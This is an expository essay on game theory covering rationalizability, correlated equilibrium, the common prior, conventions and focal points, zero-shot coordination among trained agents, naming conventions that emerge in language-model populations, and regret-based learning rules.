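Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently introduced rationalizable actions in 1984. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some conjecture about what the other player will do, and if every action that conjecture treats as possible is itself a best response to some conjecture the other player could hold, and so on. In a two-player game, one finds these actions by crossing out every action that is not a best response to any conjecture, then repeating this on the smaller game until no more actions can be removed.

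The Traveler's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, shows how far this can lead. An airline has lost identical antiques belonging to two travellers and asks each to submit a claim separately. It pays each the lower claim, then takes a penalty from whoever claimed more and gives it to the other. Suppose the possible claims are 180, 181 and 182, and the penalty is 5. The table shows what a traveller receives.

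| Own claim | Other claims 180 | Other claims 181 | Other claims 182 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 180 | 185 | 185 |
| 181 | 175 | 181 | 186 |
| 182 | 175 | 176 | 182 |

A claim of 182 is never a best response. A traveller who is certain that the other will claim 180 should also claim 180, and a traveller with any other belief does better by claiming 181 than 182. Rational travellers will therefore not claim 182, and each knows this about the other. With 182 ruled out, 180 earns more than 181 against both remaining claims, so both travellers claim 180. If travellers can claim any whole number from 180 to 300, the same reasoning rules out 300, then 299, and so on until only 180 is left. Both travellers claiming 180 is also the only Nash equilibrium.

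The procedure removes no actions in Matching Pennies or the Stag Hunt. In Matching Pennies, the row player might show heads because she expects the column player to show heads. He might show heads because he expects her to show tails, and she might show tails because she expects him to show tails. He might show tails because he expects her to show heads, which is where the chain began, so it can continue for ever.

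Harsanyi's piece of information therefore settles the Traveler's Dilemma, but a hunter learns nothing from it about whether the other hunter will go for the stag. Harsanyi could go further with the theory of equilibrium selection he developed with Selten. But that theory relies on extra principles, such as payoff dominance, and a hunter can't infer from the other's rationality that the other accepts them.

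### Aumann's reconciliation

In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) accepted the Bayesian starting point and derived from it a broader kind of equilibrium than Nash's. The game of Chicken illustrates the idea. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| Chicken | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
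| Straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure Nash equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3, which gives both actions an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67.

Suppose a third party picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only their own part. A driver who hears "Straight" knows that the other has heard "Swerve", so obeying earns 7 and swerving would earn 6. A driver who hears "Swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard either instruction. Obeying earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, while going straight would earn (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers should obey if they expect the other to, and each has an expected payoff of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

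Choosing among the Nash equilibria by a public coin toss can't give both drivers as much as 5. The secrecy is essential, because if both drivers knew the third party had picked (Swerve, Swerve), each would want to go straight.

A correlated equilibrium is a set of probabilities for joint actions such that a player who knows only their own part has no reason to depart from it. Let p(a, b) be the probability that the row player's part is a and the column player's is b, and let u be the row player's payoff. For every a and every alternative a′, the row player's condition is

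sum over b of p(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0.

The column player has a matching condition. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies both, with the two players' parts independent of each other.

Aumann's theorem starts from a list of all the ways the world might be, including what each player knows and does. The players have a common prior, meaning they start with the same probabilities for these possibilities. Each then receives private information and takes the best action given that information, and all of this is common knowledge. Aumann proved that the resulting probabilities of joint actions form a correlated equilibrium, with no third party required, and that every correlated equilibrium can arise in this way.

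In each situation where a driver swerves, swerving is at least as good as going straight, given what she knows at the time. Swerving is therefore at least as good on average across all those situations. She would calculate the same average if she knew only that her part was to swerve, so the condition for a correlated equilibrium holds.

Correlation in this sense doesn't imply collusion. Aumann gives the example of two players who went to the same business school and a third who doesn't know what the school teaches. The third may think the other two will probably act alike but be unable to guess what they will do. Bernheim and Pearce's original definition of rationalizability did not allow such conjectures. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and correlated equilibria*, considered a version that does and showed that it is equivalent to a form of correlated equilibrium in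 which the players' priors may differ. Reaching a Nash equilibrium requires stronger assumptions about what players know of each other's conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger set out these assumptions in 1995.

Aumann's theorem is of little help to a driver deciding what to do in Chicken. All three Nash equilibria are consistent with it, as is the arrangement with the third party, so the driver would still need to know which prior the two drivers share.

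### The dispute over the common prior

Aumann regarded the common prior as the only part of the model that does not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach. He argued that people with different information may reasonably hold different probabilities, but that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. He contrasted probabilities with tastes, because it makes sense to ask an expert how likely something is but not what to enjoy.

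He also showed what can happen without a common prior, using this zero-sum game. The numbers are the row player's payoffs.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Centre | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The only equilibrium is (Top, Left), where the row player wins 1 and the column player loses 1. But suppose that when the row player chooses Centre, she thinks the column player will choose Middle with probability 2/3 and Right with probability 1/3. She then expects to win 3 from Centre and only 2 from Top. Suppose also that when the column player chooses Middle, he thinks the row player will choose Bottom with probability 2/3 and Centre with probability 1/3. He then expects to win 3 from Middle and only 2 from Left. If they hold corresponding beliefs when she chooses Bottom and he chooses Right, both players act rationally on their own beliefs and always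 avoid the equilibrium. Both expect to win 3, although whatever one wins the other loses.

Aumann concluded that without a common prior the theory implies too little. That is a good reason for a theorist to want the assumption, but it gives a player no reason to believe that an actual opponent shares their prior.

Sugden objects that Aumann's argument for the common prior has a gap. Reason can't require people with the same information to disagree, but it may permit them to. To rule this out, Aumann would have to show that any body of information supports exactly one set of rational beliefs, and he doesn't. Sugden is also surprised by what the theorem implies about Matching Pennies. If heads and tails are equally good for a player, something else must prompt the choice, perhaps a psychological impulse. Yet the theorem determines how likely both players must think that impulse is, without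 using any psychology.

Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, adds evidence from financial markets, where investors seem to trade merely because they disagree about an asset's value. Investors with a common prior would not trade for that reason alone, since the buyer would learn something from the offer to sell.

Hédoin also describes an exchange between Faruk Gul and Aumann about what a prior is. If it is a set of beliefs that players actually held before they learned anything private, there is no obvious reason why they should all have held the same beliefs. If it is only a mathematical device for describing what players now believe about one another, nobody ever held it, and it is unclear what sharing it would mean. Aumann answered that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. Hédoin finds this circular, because Aumann's argument assumes that only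 information can explain why players assign different probabilities. *Bayesian Game Theorists and Non-Bayesian Players* also calls these priors a mathematical artefact.

The economist Herbert Gintis has suggested that common priors come from a common culture. If so, the assumption is more plausible for members of one community than for strangers. But a player would then have to find out whether a particular group has a common prior, and Kadane and Larkey could agree with that.

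### Where the beliefs come from

Sugden compares forecasting an opponent with forecasting the weather. Meteorologists may disagree about the chance of rain in ten days, but each can explain a forecast with records, current measurements and a theory of how weather develops. A player who knows only that the opponent is rational has no comparable evidence or theory to stop the regress that the fugitive and the pursuer faced.

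Psychological models end the regress by assuming that people stop reasoning at some point. In a level-k model, a level-1 player treats all the other player's actions as equally likely and chooses a best response. A level-2 player chooses a best response to a level-1 player, and so on. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, and separately Rosemarie Nagel, published models of this kind in 1995.

In the full Traveler's Dilemma, claims run from 180 to 300 and the penalty is 5. A level-1 player assumes the other player is equally likely to make any claim. If she raises her own claim from c to c + 1, she gains 1 for each of the 299 − c possible claims above c + 1. She loses 4 if the other claims exactly c + 1, and 5 if the other claims exactly c. Raising her claim therefore increases her expected payoff as long as 299 − c is more than 9, so her best claims are 290 and 291. A level-2 player who expects 290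 will claim 289. Each further level lowers the claim by 1, so a player would have to reach level 111 to claim 180. If the penalty is 180 instead, the expected loss from raising any claim exceeds the expected gain, and a level-1 player claims 180.

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) tested both versions on 50 economics students at the University of Virginia. Each student played each version once, with other games in between.

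| | Penalty of 180 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium claim | 180 | 180 |
| Level-1 claim | 180 | 290 or 291 |
| Average claim | 201 | 280 |
| Most common claim | 180 (nearly 80% of students) | 300 (about the same share) |

The size of the penalty does not affect the equilibrium or the set of rationalizable claims, but it moved most students' claims from one end of the range to the other. With the small penalty, students would have earned less by playing the equilibrium. Against someone who claims 300, the equilibrium claim of 180 earns 185, while a claim of 299 earns 304.

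The effect persisted with practice. In an earlier experiment by Monica Capra, Goeree, Holt and colleagues, students played repeatedly with changing partners and could claim between 80 and 200. With a penalty of 5, the average claim rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth and stayed around 190 afterwards. With a penalty of 80, the average claim over the last three rounds was 81, close to the equilibrium of 80.

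Level-1 reasoning predicts the direction of these results but not the many claims of 300, which are not a best response to any conjecture. It is a cheap mistake, however. Against another claim of 300, it earns 4 less than the best possible claim. Quantal-response models allow for this by assuming that people make mistakes but make costly ones less often. In the usual version, called logit, a player chooses action i with probability

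exp(πᵢ/μ) / (sum over all actions j of exp(πⱼ/μ)),

where πᵢ is the expected payoff from action i and μ measures how prone the player is to error. As μ approaches zero, the player almost always takes the best action, and as μ grows, the choice approaches a uniformly random one. In the quantal-response equilibrium that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, each player's conjecture matches the others' actual probabilities of choosing each action, mistakes included.

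That match is hard to justify when people play a game only once. For such games, Goeree and Holt suggest a chain of noisy responses in which the noise increases with each step of reasoning about the other player. When they fitted a model of this kind to 37 simple games, the noise grew about fourfold with each step.

Goeree and Holt also changed one payoff in a version of Matching Pennies. The row player got 80 for a match and 40 otherwise, and the column player got the reverse. They raised the row player's payoff for one of the two matches, (Top, Left), from 80 to 320. In equilibrium the row player should still choose Top half the time, because that mix depends only on the column player's payoffs, which did not change. But 96 per cent of row players chose Top, and 84 per cent of column players chose Right, which is the best response to Top.

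A level-1 column player would have been indifferent, so many column players must have thought at least one step further. At these frequencies, Top was worth about 85 to a row player and Bottom about 74. Most players in both roles therefore made the better choice against their actual opponents, even though the row players were far from equilibrium.

These results support Kadane and Larkey's advice for a single agent. Goeree and Holt observe that the best way to play depends on how others actually play. But they begin analyzing a new game with its equilibria, much as Harsanyi recommended, and then consider which mistakes would reduce a player's payoff only slightly. The models are less useful when there is no evidence about the population, because μ and the mixture of levels have to come from data.

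A player without such data can still imagine being in the other's position. In *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017) base a theory of players' conjectures on this ability, but acknowledge that people tend to assume others think as they do. For example, a hunter who reasons by best responses may expect Stag from a partner who always takes the safest action, Hare.

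### Whether a player can have such probabilities

In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, an agent's preferences among gambles define its probabilities. Alice's probability of rain is p if she is indifferent between a gamble that pays a dollar if it rains and a ticket that wins a dollar with probability p. Offering her a gamble on rain doesn't affect the weather, but offering her a gamble on what Bob will do gives her new incentives, and Bob may act differently because of them.

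Aumann and Dreze give an example in which two players each choose A or B. Each gets 7 if both choose B, 1 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise, so B is the natural choice. Suppose each player also has a side bet that pays 8 if the other chooses A. Each then gets 9 from (A, A) and still gets 7 from (B, B), while a player who chooses B against A gets 8. As with the subtraction in the Stag Hunt, best responses stay the same, but Harsanyi and Selten's theory now selects (A, A) instead of (B, B). Hiding the bet is not a satisfactory solution, since the other player may suspect that it exists.

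Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality*, shows that two of Savage's less controversial axioms are incompatible with some elementary principles of game theory. The axioms require an agent to rank all its options consistently and to prefer an option that does better whatever happens. Mariotti concludes that game theory and individual decision theory need a "divorce".

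Aumann and Dreze try to measure a player's beliefs about the others using only options she really has, which are her own strategies, the possible outcomes of the game, and lotteries over both. Suppose a hunter is indifferent between playing Stag, which pays 4 or 0, and accepting a lottery that pays 4 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. She is then treating the other hunter as 70 per cent likely to choose Stag, and this can be inferred without adding a bet to the game.

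Aumann and Dreze proved that this works in general if her preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and she always prefers a lottery that does better whatever the others do. She then ranks her options as if she had a utility for each outcome and a probability for each of the others' strategies. The probabilities may not be unique, but this never affects the expected utility of her options. For example, if two of an opponent's strategies always lead to the same outcomes, she can divide their combined probability between them in any way.

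This answers the objection about side bets, but Aumann and Dreze admit that one difficulty remains. An observer can't find out which of two strategies a player prefers by making her choose between them, because restricting her options changes the game. Their proof also takes her preferences among strategies as given, so it doesn't establish which preferences she should have. In the Stag Hunt, a player should hunt the stag only if the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. One hunter may put that probability at 70 per cent and another at 60 per cent. Both satisfy the axioms, but the first should hunt the stag and the second the hare.

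## Conventions and shared ways of reasoning

The two hunters with different estimates would have an easier choice if they came from a village where everyone had always hunted stag. Each would then expect the other to hunt stag from the village's custom, which the payoff table leaves out. Many philosophers and economists think shared practices like this usually determine which of several equilibria people play.

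### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people to match a stranger's answer without communicating. Given heads or tails, 36 out of 42 chose heads. Two of them picked at random would have matched about three times in four, compared with half the time if they had tossed coins. Schelling also asked people in New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, where their trains came in, and nearly all chose noon.

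Schelling called such answers focal points, meaning options that stand out to all the players and that each expects to stand out to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2002) turns another of his examples into a game. Liz and Robert have lost each other in a department store with four floors, and they meet only if they go to the same floor. Each should go to the second floor only if confident enough that the other will. Thinking harder about each other doesn't favour any floor. But if both love cappuccino and know this about each other, each can expect to find the other at the coffee bar.

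People in these games don't simply name their own favourite. In a 1994 study by Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden, about 6 per cent of people asked to name any day of the year said Christmas Day, but 44 per cent did when asked to name the same day as a partner. Focal points work less well when interests diverge. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich found in 2008 that players who easily matched on a prominent label often failed to do so once one option paid one of them slightly more.

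The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected in 1989 that prominence alone gives a rational player no reason to act. A player who notices that noon stands out should still go at noon only if the other player will, and the other player has the same problem. Schelling's results are good evidence of what people will do, but a player needs something more as a reason to expect noon, such as knowing that people have met at noon before.

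### Lewis's definition of convention

Precedent of this kind is central to David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). In one of his examples, the telephone exchange in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people called back, they got a busy signal, so one had to call while the other waited. Residents followed the convention that the original caller called back.

Lewis defined a convention as a regularity in how members of a population act in a recurring situation. The regularity must meet five conditions in almost every instance of that situation, and this must be common knowledge among them.

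| Condition | In the telephone example | What the condition excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Almost everyone conforms | The original caller nearly always calls back | Rules that people ignore |
| Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform | The other person waits for the call | Coincidences |
| Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about combinations of actions | Both want exactly one of them to call | Situations that are mainly conflicts |
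| If almost everyone conforms, almost everyone wants any further person to conform too | Residents want a newcomer to follow the practice | Practices that people would like others to abandon |
| There is an incompatible alternative that almost everyone would want any further person to follow, if almost everyone else did | The person who received the call could call back instead | Practices with no workable alternative |

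The fourth condition is stronger than Nash equilibrium because it covers what people want others to do as well as what they would do themselves. In the Stag Hunt with these payoffs, hunting hare fails this condition because a hare hunter wants the other to hunt stag, as Aumann noted in his argument about promises. Hunting stag meets the fourth condition but fails the fifth, because the only alternative is hunting hare, which fails the fourth. So neither practice is a convention in Lewis's sense, although both are equilibria.

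Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that the common-knowledge requirement is too demanding. An isolated community might believe that its language is the only possible one, and its words would still be conventional. Burge seems right about how we use the word "convention". But a player choosing what to do mainly needs the first two conditions, since a driver can rely on everyone keeping left without ever having considered that they could all keep right instead.

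### Hi-Lo and team reasoning

Players sometimes coordinate without precedent because one equilibrium is plainly better for everyone. The Hi-Lo game is the simplest case, and it is surprisingly hard to explain with standard theory.

| Hi-Lo | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player chooses High with probability q, High earns 2q on average and Low earns 1 − q, so High is better when q is above 1/3. Best-response reasoning does not determine q. A player who expects the other to choose Low should also choose Low, and can expect this because the other player expects Low too, and so on indefinitely. (Low, Low) is an equilibrium, and it survives both of Selten's refinements.

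A level-1 player chooses High, but for the odd reason that it assumes the other player chooses at random. Payoff dominance also selects High, but as in the Stag Hunt, it is an extra assumption.

Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach proposed in the 1990s that people in such games reason as members of a team. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the group, and does her part in it. In Hi-Lo the best combination is (High, High), so she chooses High without having to predict the other player's choice.

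Team reasoning differs from altruism. If both players cared about their total payoff, (High, High) would be worth 4 to each and (Low, Low) would be worth 2. Both would still be equilibria, and an altruist would still need to know what the other player would do.

Bacharach and Sugden disagreed about what a team reasoner should do when the other player may not be one. Sugden thought she should not cooperate without some assurance that the other will also reason as a team member. Bacharach thought she should allow for the chance that the other won't when she works out what is best for the team. Suppose the team's aim in a Prisoner's Dilemma is the largest total payoff, and one player cooperating alone raises the total from 2 to 5. Bacharach's team reasoner then cooperates however unlikely the other is to do the same, and may end up with nothing.

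One objection is that assurance brings back the original problem, because each player may be waiting for the other to provide it. Another is that the theory doesn't determine who belongs to the team. Two hunters might think of themselves as partners or as rivals, and only psychology could predict which. A player deciding alone also has to put evidence about the other player ahead of team reasoning, because High earns nothing against someone who is sure to choose Low. These objections matter less in Hi-Lo, where a player needs only a better than one-in-three chance that the other will choose High, than in the Stag Hunt, where the threshold is two in three. Team reasoning also doesn't help Liz and Robert, because meeting on any of the four floors is equally good for the team.

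### How mistakes select a convention

H. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) explains how a population might arrive at a convention without anyone planning it. In each round of his model, which he called adaptive play, two people from a large population play a game. Each looks at a random sample of recent rounds and chooses the best response to what people in the other role did. Occasionally someone chooses at random instead.

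Without these mistakes, a population playing a coordination game settles into one pure equilibrium and stays there, if each sample is small compared with the record. Which equilibrium it reaches depends on chance and on where it started. Mistakes can move the population from one equilibrium to another, but some moves need more mistakes than others. Young called an equilibrium stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as the probability of mistakes shrinks towards zero.

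Suppose everyone in the Stag Hunt looks at ten past choices. Hare hunters deliberately switch only if more than 2/3 of those choices are Stag, which takes seven mistakes. Stag hunters switch if more than 1/3 are Hare, which takes four. If players choose the wrong action once in 100 times, a given run of four mistakes has a probability of one in 100 million, and a run of seven has a probability of one in 100 trillion. The population is therefore about a million times more likely to leave Stag than to leave Hare, and only the risk-dominant equilibrium, (Hare, Hare), is stochastically stable. In Hi-Lo, the same calculation favours High.

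A population could wait millions of rounds for four such mistakes, so its history may matter for much longer than any period of practical interest. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that the result depends on mistakes being about equally likely whatever players are currently doing. If hare hunters experiment much more often than stag hunters, (Stag, Stag) can be the equilibrium that lasts.

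### Social laws for artificial agents

A designer who controls all the agents can choose a convention for them. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed social laws, which forbid some actions so that agents can pursue their own goals without getting in each other's way. For example, traffic rules might fix the direction in which robots may travel along each row of a grid. A law that leaves each agent only one action is a convention. The law must prevent conflicts without forbidding so much that agents can't reach all their goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding such a law is computationally hard in general.

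Shoham and Leyton-Brown discuss social laws alongside other methods for agents that are solving a shared problem and have no individual preferences. Agents with different owners will reliably obey a social law only if they gain nothing by breaking it.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also studied agents that reach a convention by themselves. The agents meet in random pairs, and each switches actions if another action has earned it more in total over recent rounds than its current one. In simple coordination games with two actions, a population that follows this rule for long enough is almost certain to reach a convention, even though no agent can observe the rest of the population.

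### Coordinating with strangers

Programs that learn together can develop conventions that fail with other partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. They score 1 if they both choose the same one of the first nine levers, and 0.9 if they both choose the tenth. A program trained in self-play, that is, with copies of itself, settles on one of the nine and always scores 1 with its training partner. With a separately trained program, it has a one-in-nine chance of a match.

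Their alternative, other-play, randomly relabels the partner's options during training in ways that leave the game unchanged. Swapping the nine better levers makes no difference to the payoffs, so the program can't learn to rely on any particular one of them. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both players can identify, so both choose it. If J is the expected payoff, π¹ and π² are the two players' strategies, and φ is a random relabelling, other-play chooses the strategies that maximise

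average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)).

Hu and colleagues tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25.

| Training | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an added card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
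| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

One self-play program used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second". Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play program and 9.15 with a self-play one.

Other-play requires the designer to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained Hanabi programs without this information. They used ordinary self-play with an unusually large reward for varying actions, then had each program always take its most probable action. Separately trained programs coordinated almost perfectly, and better than programs trained with earlier specialised methods. But in another cooperative game, Yokai, a reward large enough to make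 all the programs agree also made them play very badly.

A developer also needs to know whether other people's implementations of the same method will be compatible. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) paired other-play programs from 11 implementations in Yokai. The programs averaged 4.85 points with partners from a different implementation and 4.89 with separately trained partners from the same one. This is encouraging, but one team wrote all 11 implementations, so they probably differed less than those of independent developers would.

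Other-play can't help when all the options are alike, as with five cards that differ only in colour and position. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, therefore let each program see which objects its partner was attending to, so that the players could create a focal point during the game. In their card game, the players had seven steps to point at cards before choosing. The method did better with unfamiliar partners than the alternatives in all three games tested.

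These methods still depend on a convention about how to reason. For example, a program that chooses the 0.9 lever gets nothing if its partner has learned to choose the first lever. Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule independent designers should agree on, and show that if one designer uses other-play, the other cannot do better by using a different rule.

### Naming conventions among language models

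*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether groups of language models would form conventions without central direction. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model played in random pairs. Each agent chose from ten letters listed in random order, gaining 100 points if its choice matched its partner's and losing 50 if it didn't. Its prompt described its last five rounds but left out that it belonged to a group.

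With each of the four models tested, including Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, groups of agents settled on a shared letter. So did groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from 26 letters. The groups favoured some letters even when individual agents had no initial preference. For example, Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M were about equally likely to start with either. After failing to match with M and then with Q, they chose M 85 per cent of the time. After failing with Q and then with M, they chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this built up until the whole group used M.

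Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The comparable figure in an experiment with people was about 25 per cent.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the experiment from their training data and reproduce its known result. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that knowing the game doesn't tell an agent which letter to choose. They added that the models believed they had a single partner, and that a model following a memorised script would not have given way to a committed minority.

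These are good answers, but models may also agree because they share preferences from the start. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with 12 fairly small models, and ten of them formed conventions. For five of these, the first 20 interactions were all matches on the first name in the list. When each agent saw the list in a different order, these five groups took longer to agree but still settled on the same name as one another. So for copies of the same model, some names seem to be focal points before the agents have interacted.

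Group size also affects whether agents agree on a convention and which one they choose. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible recent history, and used these probabilities to simulate large groups. Larger groups settled more predictably on the same word, which was sometimes the one single agents had been less likely to choose. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models agreed on an arbitrary choice only in groups below a certain size.

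In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 simulated agents of this kind on networks where each could interact only with its neighbours. On the most unequal network, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 16 per cent when they were placed at random, 3 per cent when they had the most connections and 35 per cent when they had the fewest.

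### Bad conventions, new situations and the equilibrium objection

A population can be stuck with a convention that everyone would like to replace. If everyone chooses Low in Hi-Lo, a person who switches alone gets nothing, so each person does best by conforming, even though they would all earn twice as much if everyone chose High. A committed minority could change this if it grew to more than a third of the population, because everyone else would then do better by joining it. Until then, the minority earns less than the rest. When a fifth choose High, they earn 0.4 on average and the others earn 0.8. Passaro and colleagues' results suggest that a few well-connected agents could also replace a good convention with a bad one.

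Conventions are also a poor guide in unfamiliar situations. If a video call between six people drops, "the original caller calls back" could mean the person who arranged the meeting or the first one to join. Lewis recognised that a new situation resembles past ones in many ways, so people can follow a precedent only if the same resemblance stands out to all of them.

An equilibrium theorist can accept most of this but object that conventions are just equilibria. Lewis's conventions are equilibria, Young's populations settle into equilibria, and Hu and colleagues present other-play as an equilibrium among learning rules. The main exception is team reasoning, which can recommend cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The objection is largely correct about stable conventions, but a hunter who knows that there are several equilibria still needs to know which one to expect, and the convention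 supplies that information.

As Hédoin explains, Gintis treats a social norm as the signal in a correlated equilibrium. He compares the norm to a choreographer who observes a chance event and tells each player what to do. Suppose two drivers approach a crossroads with the payoffs of Chicken, and the norm is to give way to the driver on the right. Chance determines who is on the right. Following the norm always leads to one of Chicken's two pure equilibria, so neither driver gains by disobeying alone. This account covers conflicts of interest that Lewis's third condition excludes.

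Hédoin objects that Gintis relies on Aumann's theorem, which assumes a common prior that is hard to interpret. He suggests replacing the common prior with symmetric reasoning, in which the players draw the same conclusions from what they all observe. That is a more modest assumption, but it can still fail when people come from different places. If a driver who learned to give way to the right meets one who learned to give way to the left, they will either both wait or both go.

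## Learning rules judged by what they guarantee

If two drivers with different customs met at the same crossroads every morning, each could learn what the other does. A learning rule tells a player how to choose its next action from the history of play. Researchers have often judged such rules by whether players who all use the same one end up in equilibrium. Shoham and colleagues questioned this test because it measures how the players end up playing, not what they earn. The alternative is to judge a rule by the payoff it guarantees against a stated class of opponents, whether or not play converges.

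### Regret

Suppose a player has chosen actions a₁, …, a_T while the opponent chose b₁, …, b_T. The player's regret for action k is

R_T(k) = sum over t from 1 to T of [u(k, b_t) − u(a_t, b_t)].

A player's regret for an action k is how much more the player would have earned over T rounds by choosing k in every round, if the opponent's actions had stayed the same. A learning rule is called no-regret if the largest of these regrets, divided by T, falls to zero or below as T grows, whatever the opponent does. Hannan proved in 1957 that such rules exist.

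No-regret learning rules have to randomise. In Matching Pennies, an opponent who can predict the row player's choice wins every round, even though at least one fixed choice, always heads or always tails, would have broken even or better. Fictitious play can fail in this way because it is predictable.

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), describe a no-regret rule now usually called regret matching. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret so far, counting negative regrets as zero. If no action has positive regret, the player may choose any action. Here are five possible rounds of Matching Pennies in which the row player follows the rule.

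| Round | Row's chance of heads | Row shows | Column shows | Row's payoff | Regret for heads | Regret for tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Heads | Tails | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | Tails | Heads | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | Heads | Heads | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Heads | Heads | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 1 | Heads | Tails | −1 | 2 | 0 |

In round 1, tails would have earned 1 instead of −1, so the regret for tails becomes 2 and the row player shows tails next. After five rounds the row player has lost 1 overall. Showing heads every time would have won 1, so the regret for heads is 2.

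A short calculation shows why regret stays small. Let h and t be the regrets for heads and tails, both positive, and suppose the column player is about to show heads. With probability t/(h + t) the row player shows tails, and h rises by 2. With probability h/(h + t) the row player shows heads, and t falls by 2. Multiplying each expected change by the regret it affects gives 2ht/(h + t) and −2ht/(h + t), which cancel. On average, h² + t² therefore grows by 4 a round, the square of the change of 2 in one of the regrets. The same holds if the column player shows tails, and the growth is no faster when a regret is negative. After T rounds the expected regret is at most 2√T, which is 200 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.02 a round.

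Regret matching will average at least 0.18 a round over those 10,000 rounds against the opponent who shows heads 60 per cent of the time. Always showing heads would average 0.20. Against an opponent who knows the rule and is trying to beat it, the expected loss is at most 0.02 a round. Regret matching needs no information about the opponent in advance, whereas a Bayesian learner needs a prior over the opponent's strategies before it can start.

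In every game, a no-regret rule also achieves at least the security level in the long run, because the best single action in hindsight does at least as well as any mixture of actions, including the mixture that guarantees the security level.

### Regret for a fixed action and regret for a replacement

Suppose two people play Rock-Paper-Scissors and tie every round, showing each of the three moves equally often. Neither has any regret in the sense above, since always showing the same move would have won as many rounds as it lost. But whenever one player showed rock, the other did too, so either player would have done better by showing paper in those rounds.

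Conditional regret measures this kind of missed opportunity. For each pair of actions j and k, it adds up u(k, b_t) − u(j, b_t) over only the rounds in which the player chose j. In a game with two actions, it is the same as ordinary regret, because always playing one action changes only the rounds in which the player chose the other. Swap regret is similar to conditional regret but lets the player replace every action at once.

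Each kind of regret corresponds to a solution concept. Let p(a, b) be the share of past rounds in which the row player chose a and the column player chose b. The row player has no regret for any fixed action a′ if

sum over a and b of p(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0.

If the column player also has no regret, p is a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by committing to a single action before learning their part. A correlated equilibrium requires the condition to hold separately for each a, so nobody would gain by changing their action after learning their part. The Rock-Paper-Scissors players are in a coarse correlated equilibrium but not in a correlated one. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) traces the coarse version to Moulin and Vial in 1978 and notes that many standard no-regret rules lead to it, although nobody designed them for games.

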